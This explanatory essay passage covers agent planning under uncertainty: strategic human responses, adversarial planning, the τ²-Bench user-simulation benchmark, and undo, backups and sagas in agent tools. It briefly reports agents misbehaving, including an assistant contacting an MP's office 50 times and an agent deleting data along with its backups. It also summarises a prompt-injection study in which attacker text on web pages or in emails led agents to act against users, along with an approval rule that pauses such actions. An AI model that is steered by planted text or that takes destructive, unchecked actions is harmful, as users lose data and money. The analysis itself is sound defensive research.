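Some people react to what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent cancels an order whenever it finds a cheaper supplier, which saves $5 each time. After the third cancellation, the original supplier closes the account in retaliation, which costs the user $200. An MDP can describe this by including the number of cancellations in its state, as with the neighbours who tire of putting the ladder back. A planner that uses this MDP will stop after two cancellations.

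People can also react to what they expect the agent to do, and a longer record of the past doesn't capture that. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where the probabilities have the form Pr(s′ | s, a, π), so the next state can depend on the agent's whole policy π as well as on the current state and action.

Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests one that drives carefully on randomly chosen days and more aggressively on the rest. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving may come out clearly better. Once many such cars are on the road, drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Careful driving is now slower than it was in the test and has lost some of its safety benefit.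 They cite reports of drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars in this way.

Bargaining has the same structure. Suppose a shop agent sells an item for $100, and 10% of customers ask for $20 off. A customer who gets the discount always buys, while half of those the agent refuses walk away. With such a customer in front of it, the agent should agree, because $80 is better than a 50% chance of $100. But if the agent always agrees, customers find out and they all start asking:

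| Policy | Revenue per customer, if 10% ask | Revenue per customer, once customers know the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | $98 | $80 |
| Always refuse | $95 | $95 |

The agent loses money because each decision changes what later customers expect, even though there are no dead ends here and its probabilities for the current customer are always correct. Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's office shop, where employees learned they could talk Claude into selling at a loss.

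Learning from experience may not correct this mistake. Bell and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action in that policy must look best while the agent is following it. Such an agent can't settle on "always refuse", because agreeing looks better each time. In one example, the best policy earns 10 on average, but the agent can only settle on one that earns 5.

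### Retrying when somebody has decided to refuse

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.5, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 97% for five attempts and 99.9% for ten. But if a clerk controls the outcome and has decided to refuse, the chance of success is zero for any number of attempts.

An agent usually doesn't know which situation it is in. Suppose it asks for a £350 refund and thinks there is a 50% chance that the clerk has already decided to refuse. Otherwise, each request has an independent 50% chance of success. After five refusals, the chance that the clerk is open to persuasion is 1 in 33, so a sixth request has about a 1.5% chance of success and is worth about £5. After ten refusals, another request is worth about 17 pence. On these assumptions, the assistant that contacted an MP's office 50 times kept asking long after it made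 sense to.

Researchers in nondeterministic planning, which does without probabilities, draw the same distinction. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, define two kinds of solution:

- A **strong plan** reaches the goal within a limited number of steps, whatever the outcomes are.
- A **strong cyclic plan** may go round in circles, but the goal always remains reachable by following the plan.

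A strong cyclic plan works only under the assumption of fairness, which means that if the agent keeps taking an action in the same state, every possible outcome keeps occurring. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, describe this as expecting only a finite amount of bad luck. Outcomes decided by chance satisfy this assumption. In an MDP, the policies that reach the goal with probability 1 are exactly the strong cyclic ones, as *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* notes, so their success doesn't depend on the exact probabilities.

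The courier's safe route is a strong plan. The fast route is strong cyclic, because a breakdown only returns the van to the depot. If breakdowns happen by chance, the courier will eventually arrive by either route. If a rival sabotages the van whenever it takes the fast route, the courier will arrive only by the safe route.

Fairness can also hold without chance. Suppose a manager alternates between approving and rejecting requests. Both answers keep occurring, so an agent that needs one approval will get it by asking again. An agent that needs two approvals in a row will never get them, although it eventually would if the manager flipped a coin for each request. Aminof and colleagues use a similar pattern to show that some published planning algorithms had confused fairness with chance. The confusion is harmless if the goal is just to reach a certain state, but it can do harm if the goal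 concerns the order of events.

If somebody hostile chooses the outcomes, the agent can plan for the worst case. Tollund and Torralba (2026), in *Dominance Pruning and Heuristics in Optimal Adversarial Non-Deterministic Planning*, define the cost of a state as

V(s) = min over actions of [cost of the action + max over its outcomes of V(s′)]

leaving out any extra cost attached to particular outcomes. The agent picks the action, and an opponent picks the most expensive outcome. For the courier, the safe route costs 3 and the fast route has no upper limit, because the van can break down every time.

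Single-outcome determinization is still useful here for estimating cost. Tollund and Torralba prove that its optimal cost is never higher than the true worst-case cost, because deleting outcomes only takes options away from the opponent. In the courier's problem, the simplified cost is 1 and the worst-case cost is 3. Their planner uses such estimates to guide its search, but it doesn't follow the simplified plan.

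### Losing every round without a dead end

In the game of matching pennies, you and an opponent each show heads or tails at the same time. You win a dollar if the coins match and lose a dollar if they don't. If your opponent can predict your choice, you lose every round. If you toss your coin, you break even on average, whatever your opponent does. Even if you show heads only 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this will always show tails, and you will lose 20 cents per round on average.

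Replanning doesn't help if the new plan is also predictable. If you switch sides after every loss, an opponent who notices will switch too.

Suppose your goal is to win a single round. If you model your opponent as a tossed coin, every policy eventually wins. The model therefore has no dead ends, so the game isn't probabilistically interesting by Little and Thiébaux's conditions. But against an opponent who can predict you, any fixed sequence of choices has a goal probability of 0, while tossing a coin has a goal probability of 1. The criterion doesn't capture this difference.

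An agent can also fail because it is careful about a dead end. Jensen, Veloso and Bowling (2001), in *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning*, describe an agent that has to get past an opponent. Both choose plus or minus at the same time, and the agent gets through if the signs differ. It can try this in two places:

- **The harmless place:** If the signs match, the agent stays where it is and can try again.
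- **The dangerous place:** If both choose plus, the agent can try again. If both choose minus, it reaches a dead end.

A planner that treats the opponent's choices as random may go to the dangerous place and always choose plus there. In its model, this avoids the dead end and eventually reaches the goal. But an opponent who works out that the agent will never risk minus can always choose plus too, and the agent will then never reach the goal, even though its planner uses probabilities and avoids the dead end.

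Jensen and colleagues' planner goes to the harmless place and chooses at random. If it chooses each sign half the time, each attempt works with probability 0.5 whatever the opponent does. The agent's own random choices make the retry formula valid, so the chance of success after n attempts is again 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

Randomness would help in the dangerous place too. Suppose the agent chooses minus 1% of the time. An opponent who always chooses plus will eventually lose, after 100 attempts on average. An opponent who chooses minus lets the agent through 99% of the time. The agent therefore reaches the goal with at least 99% probability. Jensen and colleagues' planner still excludes this place, because it accepts only plans that avoid all dead ends.

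Littman's experiment shows that ordinary tests can badly miss this weakness. Four programs learned a simple one-a-side football game on a grid of 20 squares. Two used Q-learning, a standard method that treats the opponent as part of the environment. The other two used minimax-Q, which can learn to act at random and assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. Littman then froze each program's policy and trained a new opponent to beat it.

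| Learning method | Training opponent | Games won against random play | Games won against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another learner | 99.5% | 0% |
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another learner | 99.3% | 37.5% |

Games against the random player couldn't show any difference between the policies. The Q-learning policies had learned from experience to handle chance very well, but each always made the same choice in the same position, so an opponent could learn to block every attack. The minimax-Q policies should have won about half their games but won fewer, which Littman attributes to a million steps of training not being enough.

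Testing against one fixed opponent can also mislead. One Q-learning policy won 76% of its games against a program Littman wrote by hand, and the other won 26%. The policy that won more happened to have a perfect defence against that program.

### When people remove a dead end

Other people can also make a problem easier than the criterion suggests. In the roof example, the safe way down depends on someone else's help. If you were less sure of getting that help, you could still call first and climb down if nobody came. With a 50% chance of help, your chance of getting down safely would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, compared with 60% if you climbed down immediately.

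Whether a mistake leads to a dead end can depend on who is affected. Suppose an agent with only $1,000 to spend accidentally sends all of it in an irreversible payment to a regular supplier, who expects to earn $5,000 from the user over the next year. The supplier has a good reason to return the money, but a fraudster wouldn't, even though the payment system's rules are the same in both cases. The agent can recover if it paid the supplier but not if it paid a fraudster.

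But an agent can't count on people to keep forgiving its mistakes. The supplier may return one mistaken payment promptly and start charging a fee after the fifth. If the agent plans as if somebody will always correct its mistakes, it will make more of them, and people may become less willing to help.

### Tests with users and attackers

In most benchmarks, the user only supplies information, but in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) the user also has to act. The agent works in customer support for a phone company. It can look up accounts and change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer, with 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone.

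On 114 of these tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34%, o4-mini in 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 49%. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher in a version without a customer, in which the agent controlled the phone itself. The models had to fix the same faults in both versions, so much of their difficulty came from getting another person to carry out the solution.

For such an agent, "turn off airplane mode" is a request, and its nominal outcome is that the customer does it correctly. The customer might press the wrong button, misread the screen or misunderstand the question. The simulated customers varied in how comfortable they were with technology, so the same request could have different results.

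The 20 points don't measure what happens when people have opposing interests, because these customers wanted their phones to work. Some of the failures may also have been the simulated customer's fault, since Barres and colleagues found that it made critical errors in 6% of the conversations they checked. The agents were early-2025 models, and current ones probably do much better. Barres and colleagues say the same design could cover competitive conversations, such as haggling over a subscription.

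An attacker can put text in a web page or an email to make an agent act against its user. *Can You Undo It?* analyses 949 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet encountered such text. The attacker achieved their goal in 47 of them, or 5%.

Using this 5% in an MDP as the chance that an attack succeeds would be a mistake, because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can try again, change the wording and reuse whatever worked. Even if every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%.

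A rule that doesn't depend on the success rate may therefore be more useful. *Can You Undo It?* examines a rule that requires approval when an agent has read data and is about to contact any destination that isn't on an approved list. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the 47 successful attacks, and the rule would have paused the agent before all 29. Asking before every change would have caught 18 of them. The rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than asking before every change. The researchers used recorded runs, so they couldn't test how an attacker would respond to the rule.

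### Can you treat people as chance?

An obvious reply is that an agent can count how often people do things and use those frequencies as probabilities, without knowing why they do them.

Treating people's choices as chance works well when there are many people and they don't care what the agent does. If 1.7% of 1,000 people who clicked on an advertisement bought something, the true rate is probably within about 0.8 percentage points of that, and no individual customer has much reason to study the seller's policy. It also works for a single self-driving car in a large city, because other drivers meet it too rarely to learn its habits, but not once there are thousands of identical cars.

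Treating other people's choices as chance fails when somebody can gain by predicting the agent. In the earlier invoice example, payment details have a 1% chance of being fraudulent and cost $5 to confirm, so an agent that makes payments it can't reverse should check invoices above $500. If fraudsters discover this limit, they will send invoices for $499. If 10% of invoices for that amount are now fraudulent, the agent loses an average of about $50 on each one it doesn't check, ten times the cost of checking. If it estimates the rate again and lowers the limit to $50, the fraudsters can move to $49.

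Random checks leave a fraudster with no invoice size that is sure to go unchecked. Suppose the fraudster gains $499 if an invoice gets through and loses $2,000 if the agent catches it. If the agent checks a random 20% of smaller invoices, the fraudster's expected gain is about $399 and the expected loss is $400, so the fraud no longer pays. The checks cost an average of $1 per invoice. To calculate this, the agent needs to know what the fraudster stands to gain and lose, but not how often fraud happened in the past.

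Some people respond gradually to an agent's behaviour, which places them between indifferent crowds and determined opponents. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study agents that repeatedly measure how the world has responded to their policy and then compute a new one. They prove that this process settles if a small change in the agent's behaviour causes only a small change in the world. Their proof also requires a term in the objective that favours spreading behaviour over several actions.

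Matching pennies violates the first condition. If you go from showing heads 49% of the time to 51%, your opponent's best reply changes from always showing heads to always showing tails.

Even if the process settles, the result may not be the best policy. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. The more often the agent chooses *a*, the lower the reward for *a* and the higher the reward for *b*. With one choice of numbers, an agent that always chooses *b* gets a reward of 0.50 per step. Choosing *a* would give the same reward, so the agent has no reason to change. If it chose *a* 25% of the time, the reward would be 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, for an average of 0.525. But if it then replanned using those rewards, it would stop choosing *a*, and its average reward would fall back to 0.50.

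The agent can avoid this by estimating how people respond to whole policies and choosing the one with the best result after that response. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods aimed only for the stable policy, and it aims for the best one instead. But the agent may have to try a policy for long enough that people notice it.

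### What a repaired test would ask

The original test compares actions while holding everybody else's behaviour fixed. A repaired one would compare policies after other people have responded to them. Let W(π) be the chance of reaching the goal with policy π once they have. Planning for one outcome is inadequate if

W(π) > W(nominal policy)

for some policy π that the agent could follow. This doesn't require a dead end. In matching pennies with the goal of winning one round, the two sides are 1 and 0. If nobody responds to the agent's policy, W is just the ordinary goal probability.

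Calculating W exactly is rarely practical, but you can approximate it usefully by asking who decides each uncertain outcome and whether that person would gain if the agent failed. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) describes a planner that lets you record the answers by marking each action as fair or unfair. The planner then looks for a policy that may rely on retrying fair actions but not unfair ones.

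Rodriguez and colleagues also allow fairness to depend on what else the agent does. For example, an agent that answers complaints will eventually clear the queue, as long as it doesn't keep causing new complaints.

Suppose an agent has to claim a refund through a website that often times out, and a clerk then decides the claim. The timeouts happen by chance, so the agent can keep reloading the page until it works. But the clerk may refuse the same claim every time, so the plan needs a next step after a refusal, such as an official appeal or giving up. If the agent can offer to settle for less, it should also consider what the clerk will infer from the offer.

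Treating everyone as hostile would be a mistake. Few plans succeed if every colleague might refuse every request forever, and a cautious plan that does succeed can be slower. In Littman's experiment, a Q-learning policy trained against a random player finished 11,300 games against that player in 100,000 steps, while a minimax-Q policy trained the same way finished 6,500. Both won over 99% of their games, so preparing for a clever opponent mostly wasted time against a random one.

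## Can backups and undo make it safe to plan for one outcome?

A deleted folder is a dead end only if nobody can get the files back. A working backup adds a path from that state to the goal, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder can restore it and carry on.

Suppose an action causes a loss with probability p, and an attempt to recover then succeeds with probability r. The chance of a permanent loss falls from p to p(1 − r). If r is 1, the loss is no longer a dead end, so it can't make a problem probabilistically interesting. If r is less than 1, the problem is still probabilistically interesting, but ignoring the risk does less damage.

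Recovery also takes time or money, whether or not it works. If an attempt costs k and a permanent loss costs D, the expected cost of taking the risk is

p(k + (1 − r)D)

Suppose an agent is clearing out a shared drive and has a 2% chance of deleting the wrong folder, which holds work worth $10,000. Trying to restore the folder costs $200 in staff time. Checking the folder before deleting it costs $20 and always reveals the mistake.

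| Backup | r | Chance of a permanent loss | Expected cost without the check | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | $200 | Yes |
| Unreliable | 80% | 0.4% | $44 | Yes |
| Good | 95% | 0.1% | $14 | No |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $4 | No |

The check is worthwhile only if r is below 92%, so somebody has to have tested the backup before we can know whether the agent can plan for one outcome here. Over 100 such deletions, the chance of at least one permanent loss is about 10% even with the good backup, compared with 87% without any backup.

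### How many tools have an undo?

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools for agents into five classes. The tools come from 20 servers, programs that connect agents to services such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe.

| Class | Meaning | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The tool changes nothing | 62.1% |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 5.8% |
| R2 | A later action makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | 3.4% |
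| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse the change or make up for it | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the most severe class. The classification rates each tool by its broadest effect, so a database tool that can run any command gets a severe rating even if an agent mostly uses it for harmless commands. It also counts each tool once, however often agents use it. The 57% is therefore not the share of agents' changes that are irreversible.

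The researchers drafted these ratings with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe, and 6 were less severe. In the sample, 31 tools were in the draft's "restore exactly" class, but Sufi put only 2 there. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it. A single reviewer working from AI suggestions can't establish which ratings are right, but the results are a reason to test an undo before relying on it.

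### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some undo methods directly. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases somebody else then edited it too. They tried three ways to reverse the agent's edit, with the same results on all four test files:

| Later edit by somebody else | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
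|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the snapshot always brings back the original file, so a test that compares the file with the original would pass even when the restore has erased an afternoon of a colleague's work. The goal therefore has to include keeping later changes.

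The same thing happened in a small SQLite database. Deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also deleted a row somebody had added in the meantime. A safer method saved the old value before a change and put it back only if nobody had changed that row since.

Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit worked in ordinary cases. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

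The browser experiment tested whether reopening a closed tab restores unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. An agent therefore can't tell from the action "close tab" alone whether it can be undone.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about undo and used small artificial files. The experiments show how recovery can fail but not how often it does.

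### Compensation and sagas

When an agent can't restore the earlier state, it may still be able to compensate, for example by cancelling a booking. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this in databases, which they called a saga. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts it for language-model agents.

A saga divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁. Suppose an agent books a flight to Berlin and then a hotel there, then tries to book a train to Cologne. If the train is full, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight.

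Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can act on it before the agent compensates. A hotel may turn away another guest, for example. The agent may also have to pay cancellation fees, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose the train has a 10% chance of being full, cancelling the flight costs $200, and cancelling the train is free. Booking the flight first has an expected fee of $20. Booking the train first avoids that fee if the flight is sure to be available. A nominal-outcome planner assumes that every booking will succeed, so it does not distinguish between the two orders.

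SagaLLM logs each completed step outside the model's context, along with its dependencies and how to compensate for it. When something fails, SagaLLM follows the dependencies to find which other steps it must cancel or change. Separate agents check the new plan against the user's constraints.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four models on four planning problems. In one, Pat is collecting wedding guests from an airport when an accident triples travel times there. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leave for the airport at 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived at 12:40. Replanning can't work if the planner is wrong about the current state, which a permanent log helps to prevent. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but these are case studies and don't show how often compensation succeeds.

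### Undoing failed cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured the effect of undo on agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Their system works like this:

1. It records the state of the cloud system and calculates how serious the fault is from alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines.
2. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system calculates the severity again. If the repair has made things worse, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent.
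4. If the fault remains, the repair agent tries something else, up to nine more times.

STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

With GPT-4o, the system solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts and retry. When it could retry but not undo, it solved only 3, because each attempt started from whatever state the previous one had left. With a single attempt, it solved 2. Undo cleans up after failed attempts, so the retry formula roughly applies even to repairs that would otherwise leave unwanted changes behind. The sample is small and the model is old, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large.

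An average problem took 812 seconds with undo and retries, compared with 73 seconds for a single attempt. A system can also get worse during a repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the severity rises from 15 to 30 before undo brings it back to 15. Customers who try to use the service in the meantime are still affected.

STRATUS also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time, which rules out the problem of a colleague's later edits. On a second benchmark, it solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on a restart of a component clearing the simulated fault. A restart wouldn't fix a real component with a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 research review, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

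### How often do agents recover?

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, so they could measure how often an agent recovered on tasks it could otherwise complete.

In Sah and colleagues' main test, the agent's change went through but the confirmation got lost, as with the invoice that an agent pays twice. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal tasks but, averaged over three recovery methods, recovered in only 47% of the tasks they could do. In a follow-up test with the same fault, two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the normal tasks but recovered in only 21% of the tasks they could do when they simply retried. After the researchers made every service recognize repeated requests, the newer models recovered in 97%. The models were the same, so r depended mostly on the services they were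 using.

Recovery was hardest when a fault interrupted a change halfway through. On four tasks of this kind, simple retries never worked, and checking the current state before retrying worked on only one. In one of the failures, Git had left behind a file that blocked further changes, and the agent's recovery method had no way to remove it. The tests didn't cover sagas or faults during compensation.

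### Measuring how much an agent can undo

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) propose the reversibility ratio, which is the share of the tools available for a task that either change nothing or have an exact undo. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of 536 tools give a ratio of about 0.68.

Zhai and colleagues argue that tasks with a lower ratio are harder to change partway through. Their formula for the number of costly actions in effect assumes that an agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent with one tool for reading and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.5, but it may read 19 documents and send one message. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm a tool could do. An agent with 99 harmless tools and one that wipes the disk has a ratio of 0.99.

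Their experiment is more useful for deciding how far to go back. They had a user change a request while an agent was carrying it out with simulated tools. One method returned to the first action that conflicted with the new request, and another started again from the beginning. The results were about equally good, with average scores of 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method threw away an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for the second.

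Zhai and colleagues also point out that once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, no planner can avoid the cost. A planner can reduce that cost in advance by leaving such actions until last.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores individual actions from 0 to 1. An action with an exact undo scores up to 1, depending on how confident its human rater was. An action that the agent can only compensate for loses part of its score, and an irreversible one scores 0. If an undo takes several steps, the weakest step determines the score. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

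Suppose cancelling a flight scores 0.7 because the airline keeps part of the fare. POLAR would block the booking whether the ticket cost $50 or $5,000, even if the user was very unlikely to cancel. The score measures how well an agent could recover, but the agent also needs p and D to decide whether to take the risk.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on customer-service tasks with six models in three domains. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR also never runs the undo steps it finds, so they might not work.

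### Where undo fails

An agent may be able to delete the backup along with the data. The PocketOS deletion removed the backups that the company could see, and the script that deleted 48,218 files also damaged the project's Git database. In the recovery formula, r is the chance that recovery works after the accident in question. If the same command deletes the data and its only backup, r is zero, even if the backup had been reliable until then. Keeping a copy under a separate account that the agent can't use avoids this.

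Undo periods also run out. If a bin keeps deleted files for 30 days and the user opens a folder only every 90 days, r is at most 33% for a deletion at a random time, even if restoring files from the bin always works.

Without a record of the earlier state, an agent may have to guess what to restore. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this with changes to an agent's own instructions. Restoring a saved copy brought back the agent's earlier behaviour, but an undo that a model wrote without the copy didn't. Neither method could take back the answers users had already received. For the same reason, r is zero for most disclosures.

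Restoring an agent's own memory can cause new mistakes. If an agent pays an invoice and the surrounding program then returns it to a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent may pay again. It may also regain a permission that should have expired. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that discusses both problems, finds that researchers often describe rollback methods but almost never measure how well agents recover.

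Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an agent that pays a deposit on a rental flat and then has to send documents to the letting agency. The agency's agent asks for far too much private information, so a security program halts the process. The private information stays safe, but the user loses the deposit and the flat. Bhatia and Neuman propose that permission for an action like this payment should come with a compensating action, so that the agent can do more after a halt than report an error.

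### Does undo encourage risk?

A reliable undo should encourage some risks. On the shared drive, skipping the check is the better choice once r is above 92%.

But an agent that takes more risks because it has a backup can cancel out the safety the backup provides. Suppose the check catches only 95% of mistakes. With the check and no backup, the chance of a permanent loss is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. With no check and a backup that works 95% of the time, it is also 0.1%. An agent that stops checking because it has a backup saves time but is no less likely to lose the files. If the backup actually works only 80% of the time, the chance of a permanent loss is 0.4%, four times what it was before the agent had a backup.

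Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if recovery becomes easy and reliable, developers will have less reason to build good checks of what the user wants and may rely on recovery instead. They base this hypothesis on the idea from safety engineering that people take more risks when they feel protected, but they offer no measurements to support it.

Chen and colleagues present the same effect as an advantage, because undo lets agents attempt "ambitious, complex repairs". STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems in its main test. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare how risky individual repairs were with and without undo.

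Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. One way to measure it would be to give an agent the same risky tasks many times, tell it in half the runs that a backup exists, and count how often it checks before acting in each half. The backup should be broken in some of the runs where the agent is told it exists, because skipping a check does permanent damage when the backup doesn't work.
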